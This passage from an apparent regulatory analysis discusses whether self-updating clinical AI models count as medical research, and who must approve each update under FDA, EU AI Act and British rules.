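Some of these problems might be reasons to treat continual learning as medical research. When a model updates itself in use, nobody knows in advance whether the next version will be better, and patients bear the risk while it learns from their outcomes. Similar uncertainty in a drug trial would call for an ethics committee, informed consent and a plan for stopping early.

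US rules broadly define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that retrains a model to improve its own care is usually doing quality improvement, which does not count as research. The FDA makes a similar distinction. Its questions for companies include whether the data collection for an update complies with the rules protecting people in research, but its guidance does not class the update itself as a study.

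The argument for treating automatic retraining as research is strongest when the hospital changes patients' care in order to learn, such as by withholding predictions from a randomly chosen group or assigning follow-up appointments by chance. It is also fairly strong for a model like Tent, which can go through thousands of versions that nobody has tested separately. It is much weaker for a quarterly recalibration that has already passed a test on recent patients. Leaving the outdated model in place also exposes patients to risk without their being asked for consent.

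Applying research rules to every update would be impractical. A hospital cannot ask each new patient to agree to this month's version of an early warning score, and patients who refused would still be on a ward where nurses used it. The rules also would not necessarily require a person to review each update. An ethics committee would approve a protocol at the start, much as the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the software could then update itself within that protocol.

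Two features of research would still be worth copying. Large trials often have an independent committee that monitors results as they arrive and can recommend stopping, whereas under a PCCP the company does most of the monitoring itself. Researchers also tell trial participants what is happening. Hospitals could tell patients that a model learns from their records, even if they do not ask for consent to each update.

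### Who has to approve each update

None of the three regimes requires a regulator or hospital committee to approve every update, but American rules come close to requiring approval inside the company. In its letter clearing Contour ProtégéAI+, the FDA reminds MIM that manufacturers must review and approve changes to a device's design and production and document the approval, even when a change needs no new application. For a model that people retrain, this in effect requires someone at the manufacturer to review the update before release.

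It is less clear how this duty applies to software that retrains and releases itself. On one reading, the company approves the updating method and its limits once, and every later version counts as the device working as designed. On a stricter reading, someone has to approve each version, which would rule out automatic retraining. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates favours the first reading, but the 2024 guidance does not explain how such updates would satisfy the duty to review and approve changes.

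The EU AI Act requires companies to have procedures for managing modifications, but it does not require a person to approve each one. Approval in advance can be enough under the Act for changes planned at the first assessment, though the device rules may still require the notified body to review some of them again. In Great Britain, the approved body's role depends on whether a change is substantial, and companies handle smaller updates through their own quality procedures.

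The hospital is in the weakest position. The FDA suggests that companies consider letting users read about an update before it takes effect, or opt out of it, but requires neither. MIM's customers can decide whether to install an update, but a hospital that buys a different product may have that choice only if it negotiates for it in the contract.
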